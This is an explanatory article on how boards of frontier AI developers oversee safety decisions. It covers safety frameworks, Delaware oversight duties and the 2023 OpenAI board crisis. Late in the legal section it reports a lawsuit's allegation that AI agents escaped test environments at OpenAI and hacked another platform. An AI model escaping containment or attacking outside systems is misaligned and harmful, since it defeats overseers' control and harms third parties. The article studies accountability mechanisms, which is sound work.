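# Board accountability and governance disclosure at companies building high-stakes AI

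## What boards do and why AI safety decisions reach them

A board of directors appoints and removes a company's chief executive and oversees its management. At the few companies that train the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that oversight extends to whether a model is too dangerous to develop further, whether staff may use it inside the company, and whether the public may have it. Board accountability means making directors and senior executives answer for those decisions. Outsiders hardly know what to ask about them without governance disclosure, which is published information on who makes safety decisions, under what rules, and whether people followed the rules.

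### Directors, executives and committees

The chief executive runs the company, hires the other senior managers, sets the pace of work and makes or approves most large decisions. Directors meet periodically and do not manage the company day to day unless they are also executives. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes directors' work in its principles of corporate governance. They guide strategy, oversee major spending, decide how much risk the company will accept, and align executives' pay with its longer-term interests. They also choose the chief executive and replace him or her when necessary. This is their most drastic power, but a dismissal is not always final. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and he was back within days.

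Chief executives often sit on the board, and some chair it. An independent director has no job at the company and no significant financial tie to its management. Boards have independent directors because someone whose salary depends on the chief executive is badly placed to judge the chief executive. But a director who is independent of management may not be independent of a controlling shareholder, who can often pick the directors and may also be the chief executive.

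Boards delegate some of their work to committees. An audit committee, for example, oversees the accounts and internal controls. A board safety committee, whatever the company calls it, is a group of directors who oversee safety. The board decides what powers the committee has, so one may be able to halt a release while another can only comment on it. Under the OECD's principles, the full board normally stays responsible for the decisions either way.

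Directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, although the OECD also expects them to deal fairly with workers, customers and affected communities. Some AI developers have chosen to be public benefit corporations, a form of for-profit company that goes further by requiring directors to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Directors still largely decide how much weight each deserves.

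### Frontier developers and what they publish

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines these more precisely as models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds may change, because the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to revise the definitions, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

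Most of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A typical framework names a threshold, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that threshold. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025); nine of the twelve included conditions for halting a deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Keeping these commitments is likely to be expensive when the time comes.

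Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, a report describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Under SB 53, a large developer can use the system card to summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The act's list of contents for that report does not include who approved the release.

Much of a model's important use may happen inside the company that developed it, before or without public release. This is called internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that employees often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or launch training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do.

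### Why the chief executive should not decide alone

An ordinary bad product hurts the company that sells it, because customers leave or sue. But the worst AI accidents could fall mostly on people who never dealt with the developer, including some not yet born, who cannot penalise it. As an indication of scale, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) draws the standard economic conclusion that companies will under-invest in preventing harms that other people bear.

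Lawsuits and damages are supposed to push such costs back onto the company, but they can do so only up to a limit. According to one comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the views of 272 experts, developers stand to gain trillions of dollars from AI that can automate the whole economy, but would never face liability for the deaths if that AI led to human extinction. Smaller disasters raise the same problem because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Once damages exceed that amount, any further harm costs its owners nothing.

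Managers gain from releasing models quickly. A release brings in revenue and keeps the company level with its competitors, whereas nobody sees the accident that a delay prevented. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the pressure from rival companies and from the contest between the United States and China, and cites a 2024 estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days. A six-week delay would take up more than a third of that time. Even without being reckless, a person who has spent a year on a model and owns shares in the company will tend to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably.

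A public release produces complaints from users, studies by researchers and stories in the press. Internal deployment produces none of these, as Kwon and Casper observe, and outsiders learn about it mainly when the company chooses to disclose information. It is also hard for outsiders to tell how much risk a developer considers acceptable. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note that AI developers set theirs implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, and that most third parties cannot determine what it is.

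Directors can ask for an AI system's test results, and they have authority over the person who wants to launch it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) argues that boards should be well informed mainly because they have more influence over management than other actors do. A board could, for example, block a partnership with the military.

Independent directors can correct for a manager's personal stake in a launch, but they are much less likely to correct for the company's stake. They work in the interest of shareholders, who also profit from speed. Directors are no more exposed than the chief executive to harm that falls on people outside the company, so a board cannot be the only check.

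### What directors do not know

The other, more practical weakness of boards is that managers write most of what directors read. The OECD acknowledges that non-executive directors typically have less access to information than key managers, and suggests giving them direct contact with the head of risk and the internal auditor, plus independent advice at the company's expense. The gap is probably wider than usual with AI. Managers may report that a model stayed below a danger threshold when the test was too easy or the testers had an earlier version of the model, and a director has to know a fair amount even to ask about such problems.

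Boards can get help from internal auditors, who test whether a company's controls work and report to the board instead of to management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that internal audit would give directors a more accurate picture of risk and give worried employees somewhere to raise concerns. He concedes that it slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability to spot bad practice.

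Boards can also get help from outside the company. An external auditor is a firm that checks a company's controls and statements against set criteria, while an external evaluator is a group that tests models or reviews a developer's risk assessment. Management has less influence over both than over internal staff, but they usually know less about the facts because they may lack context and the company may not want to show them sensitive material. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks on frontier developers dealt mostly with particular model capabilities and security certifications. They found little evidence that anyone was checking the companies' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. That may change under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, whose signatories promised to have an external auditor and a board committee to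 evaluate audit reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

Before the accord, few companies gave their boards much of a role in written policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies on board-level oversight of risk. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic 25%, and the other nine 10% or less. In most cases, the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead. These grades measure written policy, so a board with a low score might still be doing a good deal in practice. OpenAI's high score rests on language under which "the Board may reverse a decision", which doesn't show that the board has ever reversed one.

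### Accountability, responsibility and transparency

Most of the AI literature borrows its definition of accountability from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences need only be possible, and they can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. *LAAF* (2026), which applies this idea to products built on language models, makes explicit that the forum also needs standards to judge by.

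*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes responsibility as explicit obligations defined in advance. A company's head of safety may be responsible for testing a model for dangerous capabilities, but she is accountable for it only if someone can later require her to explain why the tests missed something, and can act on her answer.

Transparency means that information is available. Bovens regards it as only a prerequisite for accountability, because publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. A developer could publish a 200-page system card that nobody has a duty to read or the power to act on.

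Accountability at an AI company has two levels. Executives answer to the board, and the board answers to shareholders, courts, regulators and, less formally, the public. Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to a decision that involved many people. Testers, security staff, product managers, lawyers and the chief executive all handle a model release before any director hears of it.

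### One release decision, link by link

Accountability in practice requires someone with a duty, the power to act on it, and the information to do so. Their decision must be recorded, and failure must have a consequence. The company must also publish information, and outsiders must check it and then respond.

In a hypothetical case, a developer is two weeks from launching a model. Under its safety framework, it will not release a model that can help novices make biological weapons until the safeguards reliably block such help. Testers find that the model has that ability and that the safeguards fail in one attempt in twenty. The head of safety wants six more weeks. A competitor is about to launch, and the chief executive wants to go ahead.

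Suppose the board's safety committee has a *duty* to review any release of this kind. Without that duty, the committee could leave the matter to the chief executive, and if something went wrong, no director would have failed to do their job.

The committee also has the power to postpone the launch. If it could only advise, the chief executive could hear its concerns and still release the model on the planned day.

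For *information*, the directors get the testers' own report, including the one-in-twenty failure rate, and they question the head of safety without the chief executive in the room. Otherwise they might have read in a summary that the safeguards were performing well, which is true of nineteen attempts in twenty, and approved in good faith a launch they would have stopped had they been better informed. This gap is the hardest to notice because a badly informed board looks much like a well informed one, even to its own members.

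The committee decides that the launch can go ahead only when the failure rate is below one in two hundred. The *recorded decision* contains that number, the evidence, the reasons and the names of those who disagreed. Without this record, people who agreed with the decision might believe a year later that they had doubted it, and might remember the required failure rate only as "a significant improvement".

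Three weeks later the competitor's model is doing well, and the chief executive launches with the failure rate at one in fifty. Now there has to be a *consequence*, such as the board withholding his bonus or replacing him. If the board does nothing, managers will treat its next condition as a suggestion.

So far all of this has happened in private. With *publication*, the system card discloses that the model crossed the threshold, what condition the committee set, and that the company launched the model before the safeguards met that condition. Without that disclosure, customers, regulators and the people at risk don't know there was a condition. If the dispute had been about internal deployment, there might have been no system card. SB 53 partly covers that case by requiring large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally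 every three months. The summaries are confidential, so the public does not see them.

*Checking* matters because a company can describe these events accurately and still omit important facts, for example by writing only that "the board's safety committee reviewed the release." An external auditor who compared the published account with the minutes would find the broken condition, and an external evaluator who repeated the safeguard tests would find the one-in-fifty failure rate. If neither has access, readers have to trust the company's description.

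The *outside response* comes last. A regulator might open an investigation, a large customer might suspend its contract, or shareholders might vote against the directors who let the matter pass. If nobody acts, the chief executive keeps the market share he gained by breaking the safety promise, even though the public has an accurate, independently checked account of what happened.

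## The legal duties of directors and officers

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, and American courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes over directors' duties to their company. Many of those disputes go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where a judge decides without a jury. Appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

Directors and officers (the senior executives) owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit and not their own. Neither duty is about safety as such, so directors have to concern themselves with a dangerous product mainly because it could ruin the company or break the law.

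### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware judge presumes that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information, and in what they believed to be the company's interest. Unless a claimant rebuts that presumption, the judge will not ask whether the decision was a good one. Defenders of the rule usually argue that judges know how the decision turned out, while the directors did not, and that directors who had to pay for honest mistakes would refuse sensible risks.

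The rule protects both cautious and hasty boards. In the previous section's hypothetical release, safeguards against biological weapons failed in one attempt in twenty. Directors who read the testers' report and delayed the launch by six weeks would be protected from claims by shareholders who lost money on the delay. They would probably also be protected if they read the report and launched anyway, as long as no law prohibited the launch.

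Boards can also remove a chief executive without much legal risk. In *DSM HoldCo v. Demoulas*, decided in April 2026, the Court of Chancery upheld a board's dismissal of a long-serving and very successful chief executive. According to Mondaq (2026), the court held that directors may act on credible risks without waiting for harm. So a board that wants to stop a launch faces little legal risk under Delaware law, but the business judgment rule gives it no incentive to do so.

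Delaware also lets companies put a clause in their charters that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, even grossly negligent ones. Most large companies have done so. Since 2022 the clause can also cover senior officers, except in suits on the company's behalf. The clause cannot excuse bad faith or disloyalty, so serious cases against directors are nearly always about bad faith.

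### Caremark and the duty of oversight

The business judgment rule covers decisions, but a disaster may come from something the board never discussed. Caremark International was a health care company whose employees paid doctors for referring patients, which federal law prohibits. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent it. In 1996 the judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, because the board had a compliance programme and the evidence against it was weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes his warning that failure of oversight was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a claimant to win on.

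The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the idea ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors breach the duty of oversight if they made no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its reports. In either case the claimant has to show bad faith. This makes the duty part of the duty of loyalty, as Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures* explains, and means the charter clause does not protect directors who breach it. Gross negligence is not enough to show bad faith. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn (2026) writes that directors "must know that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations."

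In a more extreme version of the claim, directors knowingly have the company break the law because it is profitable. Directors may not do this even if the profits are many times larger than the fines. The standard example is Massey Energy, a coal company where 29 miners died in an explosion in 2010. Shareholders alleged that the chief executive dominated the board and knowingly flouted mine safety laws to cut costs.

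Directors and officers owe this duty to the company, so the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. Because directors seldom vote to sue themselves, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. The shareholder must first show, with specific facts, that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter impartially, usually because they would probably be liable themselves. The shareholder must do this before getting the right to question witnesses or demand emails, and most suits end at this stage. When lawyers say that an oversight claim "survived", they mean only that it got past this stage.

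### Ice cream, aircraft and human resources

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made only ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak in its products killed three people. According to Mondaq, the company had to recall all its products, close its plants for months and accept a rescue investment on terms that cost existing shareholders heavily. Increasingly serious food safety problems had come to light before the outbreak, but the board's minutes had no record of directors discussing them.

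The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, but the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated it in 2019. Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations in general, but JD Supra notes that management alone decided whether those reports covered food safety. The court held that this was not enough for a risk it called "mission critical", and that the board had to make some effort of its own to stay informed about it. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stressed that the facts were unusual.

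Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) reported that the case went to trial in February 2026, more than ten years after the outbreak. The court had not ruled by early April, when Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, even though their testimony about how they monitored warnings had evidently surprised the court.

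Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery let the claim proceed on both tests. No board committee was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, the full board did not discuss it regularly, and the company had no set process for passing employees' safety complaints to the directors. According to the complaint, the directors treated the first crash largely as a publicity problem and accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe. The case settled for $237.5 million and many reforms. Boeing created a safety committee of independent directors, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and split the jobs of chief executive and chair.

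The McDonald's case of January 2023 extended the duty of oversight to officers. Shareholders alleged that the company's global head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. He argued that only directors owed this duty. The Court of Chancery disagreed and refused to dismiss the claim (the decision is listed on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page). An officer's duty usually covers only their own area and includes reporting serious warnings to superiors or the board. Weeks later the same judge dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors because they had responded by firing the executive, revising policies and introducing new training.

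At an AI developer, the McDonald's ruling would apply to a head of safety who saw a failed test and kept the result from the board. It would also apply to a chief executive, who is responsible for the whole company. But a claim against an officer belongs to the company, so a board that is not itself implicated can generally decline to bring it.

An accident tested Boeing's reforms in January 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and not put them back. Eight people had minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, listing ninety-five pages of warnings from reports to the board. In August 2026, Zurn dismissed the entire case, including the claims against thirteen officers.

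By then safety was on the agenda of every board meeting, and the safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Zurn found that many of the supposed red flags were ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce. Others, such as reports of stray debris inside aircraft, were unrelated to the missing bolts, and a warning has to resemble the harm that followed to count as a red flag. She called them "yellow flags" at most, and was wary of turning thorough reporting into evidence against the people who had asked for it.

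The ruling's treatment of Boeing's certification problem is less comforting. Directors knew that workers kept wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and they learned from a 2023 report that the problem had been steady since 2021 and that management's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn still regarded this as a risk that managers were working on, not as a warning that required the board to step in. On this reading, directors can meet their duty by receiving reports and seeing that management is responding, even if the response isn't working. The ruling may make it harder to hold directors and officers liable for failed oversight, as Yim, Cohen and Weiden (2026) suggest in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*.

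### Applying the duty to AI

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Older cases still give a fair idea of how a court would decide such a claim.

Dangerous capabilities seem about as central a risk for a frontier developer as listeria is for an ice cream maker. A board that let the chief executive decide whether to mention them would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's board. *Operational AI Washing*, by the law firm Akerman, likewise treats good-faith monitoring of AI as a duty the board has before any disclosure or lawsuit. The low grades that most developers' safety frameworks got for board oversight in 2025 would be awkward evidence in such a case, although a court would give more weight to the board's minutes. But the first test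 is easy to pass, and a committee that regularly received a report on test results would probably satisfy it.

A claimant would find the second test harder to meet. Suppose that in the hypothetical release the directors did nothing after learning that the chief executive had launched at a failure rate of one in fifty, against their condition of one in two hundred. If the condition was only the company's own rule, they could say that a competitor was gaining ground and that they judged the remaining risk acceptable. They would probably win, because Delaware judges distinguish between business risks, which one ruling that Zurn quotes calls "shades of gray", and legal compliance, which it calls "black and white".

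The directors would be in a much weaker position if the launch broke a law. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If the framework prohibited release until the safeguards met a stated standard, launching below that standard would be illegal, and directors who knowingly allowed it would look more like Massey's. They could no longer defend themselves by saying that the launch was worth the risk. The law also makes it harder for them to claim ignorance. *Corporate Governance 2026* (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, 2026) points out that large developers must share whistleblowers' disclosures with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone the disclosure is about.

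This could go wrong in at least three ways. The developer writes the framework and can loosen it before a launch, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A condition that appears only in the board's minutes, like the one in two hundred, may not be part of the framework at all. And a derivative suit requires a loss to the company. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for these companies, so the loss would have to come from customers leaving or victims suing. A developer whose lawyers worry about oversight claims also has a reason to write vaguer commitments.

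In 2026, shareholders filed oversight-type claims over AI that concerned copyright and privacy. In August, a shareholder accused Apple's directors and executives of knowingly training AI on copyrighted works, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that in November another shareholder accused Alphabet's board of ignoring warnings about unlawful training on creative works and people's voiceprints. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), the Alphabet complaint names thirteen directors and officers, cites earlier lawsuits as proof that they knew of the legal risk, and seeks damages for Alphabet and better oversight of compliance with copyright and biometric law.

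Both suits are in federal court in California, and both allege an unlawful business strategy. Such claims fare better under the Delaware cases because the claimant can point to an existing law that the company allegedly broke, such as copyright or biometric privacy law. A claimant would find it much harder to identify a law against training a model that is too capable.

The case against directors might be stronger if an AI system escaped its developer's control, at least the second time it happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other nonprofits, alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from their test environments inside OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. If a similar escape later cost the company billions, the first one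 would be a far more specific warning than anything Boeing's directors had read about bolts. Even so, directors who had asked for an investigation and seen managers tighten the containment would probably not be held liable.

### The balancing duty and who can enforce it

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors have a legal duty to balance profit with other interests. The public benefit named in Anthropic's charter is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

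In practice the duty gives directors more freedom than guidance. They satisfy it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Under that standard, a board could give up a year's revenue for safety, or release a risky model because it might help cure diseases. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors who have no conflict of interest but get the balance wrong are not treated as acting in bad faith under the clause that protects them from damages, so a successful claimant would be more likely to get a court order than money.

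Only shareholders can enforce the duty. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the public benefit, so a person harmed by a model has no claim under it. According to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 367*, shareholders who sue must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

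For a company of Anthropic's size, the two thresholds are far apart. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading. At that price, 20,583 shares are worth $2 million. The same article values the company at about $1.75 trillion, which would make two per cent worth $35 billion. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives a lower value, perhaps because the shares were counted differently, and two per cent of that would be $26 billion. Since the lower threshold applies, a pension fund or a few early employees can now bring a claim that would have required some of the world's largest investors before the listing.

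OpenAI had not listed its shares by then, and at a private company the 2% threshold applies in full. Claimants against a private developer worth $500 billion would together need to hold $10 billion of its stock. Five hundred employees with $20 million each would reach that amount, but all of them would have to be willing to sue their employer. Otherwise, only a handful of the biggest shareholders could bring a claim, and they usually have easier ways to influence the company.

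A shareholder could also use the balancing duty to complain that directors care too much about safety. People who own $2 million of a company's stock may not represent everyone else's interests well, although some of them will be employees or foundations with motives besides financial return.

The threshold applies only to claims about the balancing duty. In Delaware, one share is enough for an ordinary oversight claim, provided the shareholder owned it at the time of the wrongdoing and keeps it during the suit. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares to bring any derivative suit. SpaceX, which also builds frontier models, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. ABC News put its market value at close to $1.95 trillion in November 2026, so a 3% stake would be worth about $58 billion.

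### Getting hold of the board's records

A shareholder who can sue still needs specific facts. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing, if they can show some credible basis for suspecting it. In the second Boeing case, Zurn ruled that the claimants had to base their complaint on such records alone and could not use evidence from parallel litigation (*Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*, Today's General Counsel, 2025).

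The right to inspect company records can help shareholders bring oversight claims. After Regions Bank paid a $50 million penalty to a regulator and about $141 million to its customers, a shareholder's request produced nearly 20,000 pages, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action*. The court allowed the resulting oversight claim to proceed.

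The shareholder made that request in 2022. In March 2025, Delaware's legislature narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records to a list of mostly formal documents: the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials that directors received in connection with their decisions, annual financial statements, directors' independence questionnaires and a few others. Shareholders must describe what they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to their purpose. Previously, a court could order a company to hand over emails and text messages if its formal records were inadequate. Now a shareholder who wants anything beyond the list generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential. If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

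Shareholders of an AI developer would now usually be unable to obtain a tester's message warning that a safeguard had failed, unless someone had included it in the directors' papers. This probably most affects claims that directors ignored a warning, since informal messages often show what directors knew. It has less effect on claims that the board had no reporting system. Blue Bell's shareholders got their case reinstated largely because of what was missing from the minutes, and shareholders can still obtain minutes.

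Detailed records also help directors. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), whose firm defended Boeing, advise boards in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* to keep contemporaneous records of investigations and follow-up, because the court relied on such records when it dismissed the case. This advice is good for safety as well as litigation, but a board could follow it by filing reports that nobody acts on.

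### Objections and replies

Claimants rarely win oversight cases. A judgment against directors after a full trial would be a novelty, and many suits that survive dismissal settle for a fraction of the claim. In July 2025, Meta's shareholders took an $8 billion claim over privacy violations to trial. It was perhaps the first such trial against directors of a listed company, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, and the case settled on the second day for $190 million. A takeover can also end a suit, as it did for the Massey claimants, because shareholders who no longer own the company usually lose the right to sue on its behalf.

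Defenders of the doctrine can reply that claims do survive motions to dismiss in industries with detailed safety rules. Bonadurer, in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, describes a September 2025 decision in which the Court of Chancery let most of a case proceed against former directors and officers of the drug maker Teligent over compliance with drug regulations. But this is only modestly encouraging for AI, where such rules are few and new.

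Defenders also argue that the duty works mainly through the advice boards get. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that often advises boards, tells clients that liability is rare where committees receive reports on critical risks, respond to them and document that they did so. Boeing is the best available test of whether this makes products safer, and the result is mixed. The first lawsuit led to a safety committee and far better reporting at Boeing, but within two years of the settlement's approval a plane left the factory without four bolts. The new system did protect the directors from liability, and it may have prevented other accidents.

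Delaware is unlikely to make the duty much stricter while other states are trying to attract its companies. Bloomberg Law quoted a corporate lawyer who thought a ruling against Blue Bell's directors could put Delaware at a disadvantage to Nevada and Texas. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) describes the Boeing dismissal as particularly significant because of this competition.

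Another objection is that damages go to the wrong people. The $237.5 million from the first Boeing case went to Boeing, not to the families of the 346 dead. Supporters answer that derivative suits exist to discipline directors, and that compensation comes by other routes. In 2025, Boeing agreed with the Justice Department to pay the families and other beneficiaries another $444.5 million, but compensation of this kind depends on the company being able to pay.

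It is also hard to discipline directors through lawsuits when someone else pays. Delaware lets a company pay its directors' legal costs in a derivative suit but not what they owe in a settlement, so companies buy directors' and officers' insurance, which can cover both. Insurers paid the Boeing settlement. Policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a court has finally established it, which gives directors a strong reason to settle before judgment. The counterarguments on this point are weaker. Insurers can charge a badly run board more or refuse to cover it, and a director who has spent days explaining the minutes under oath will not want to repeat the experience. A director who loses at trial for bad faith may have to pay personally, but directors know that this hardly ever happens.

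People injured by an AI system cannot enforce any of these duties and have to rely on other law. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary negligence law already gives some force to voluntary AI safety standards. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found the owner negligent because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped an inexpensive safeguard could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors had skipped it too.

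The nonprofits behind the November 2026 complaint are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under a different law, California's unfair competition statute. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports their central allegation, that the companies are knowingly building technology that could be catastrophic for humanity. Under this statute, the nonprofits don't have to own shares or show that a board acted in bad faith. But they are seeking a court order, not damages, and the defendants are companies and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, not individual directors or officers.

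## Who appoints directors and who can overrule them

A board can overrule a chief executive only while its members keep their seats. At most Delaware companies, whoever holds a majority of the votes elects the directors and can usually remove them without giving a reason. In the hypothetical release, a safety committee refused to allow a launch until the safeguards' failure rate fell below one in two hundred. If the chief executive held 60% of the votes, he could replace the committee's members and ask the new ones to drop the condition. He probably wouldn't have to, because directors who owe him their seats would seldom set such a condition, even though they could still count as independent.

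OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to have someone other than founders and investors choose most or all of their directors. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX leave that choice to their founders.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat and no say in choosing directors, giving the board a degree of independence from investors that few large companies' boards have had.

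The board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, president and chair Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley). On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026), but they gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

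Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night, the directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and it soon told other employees they could follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Many signatories also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

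By late Tuesday, four days after the dismissal, the board had agreed to Altman's return. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The investigators concluded that the old board had acted within its authority and had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development, but that his conduct had not required dismissal. They also criticised the old directors for moving quickly, without a full inquiry, and without warning the company's main partners or letting Altman respond. Altman then rejoined the board.

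This account is open to question because OpenAI never published the full report, and the board that commissioned it was created by the deal that brought Altman back. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. If so, the dispute was partly about safety after all, because a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot trust what the chief executive tells it.

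OpenAI's directors gave way in November 2023 because the employees could leave and Microsoft, which had plenty of computing power, was ready to hire them. Their departure would have left the nonprofit in control of a nearly empty company. Nobody had outvoted the board, and no court had overruled it. The directors might have done better if they had published an explanation, chosen a replacement CEO whom the staff respected and called Microsoft a day earlier, but even a well-prepared board would have had trouble with nine in ten employees against it.

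### OpenAI's two boards

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its commercial business as a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to review the plan because they supervise charities in their states, including OpenAI's nonprofit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the business, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

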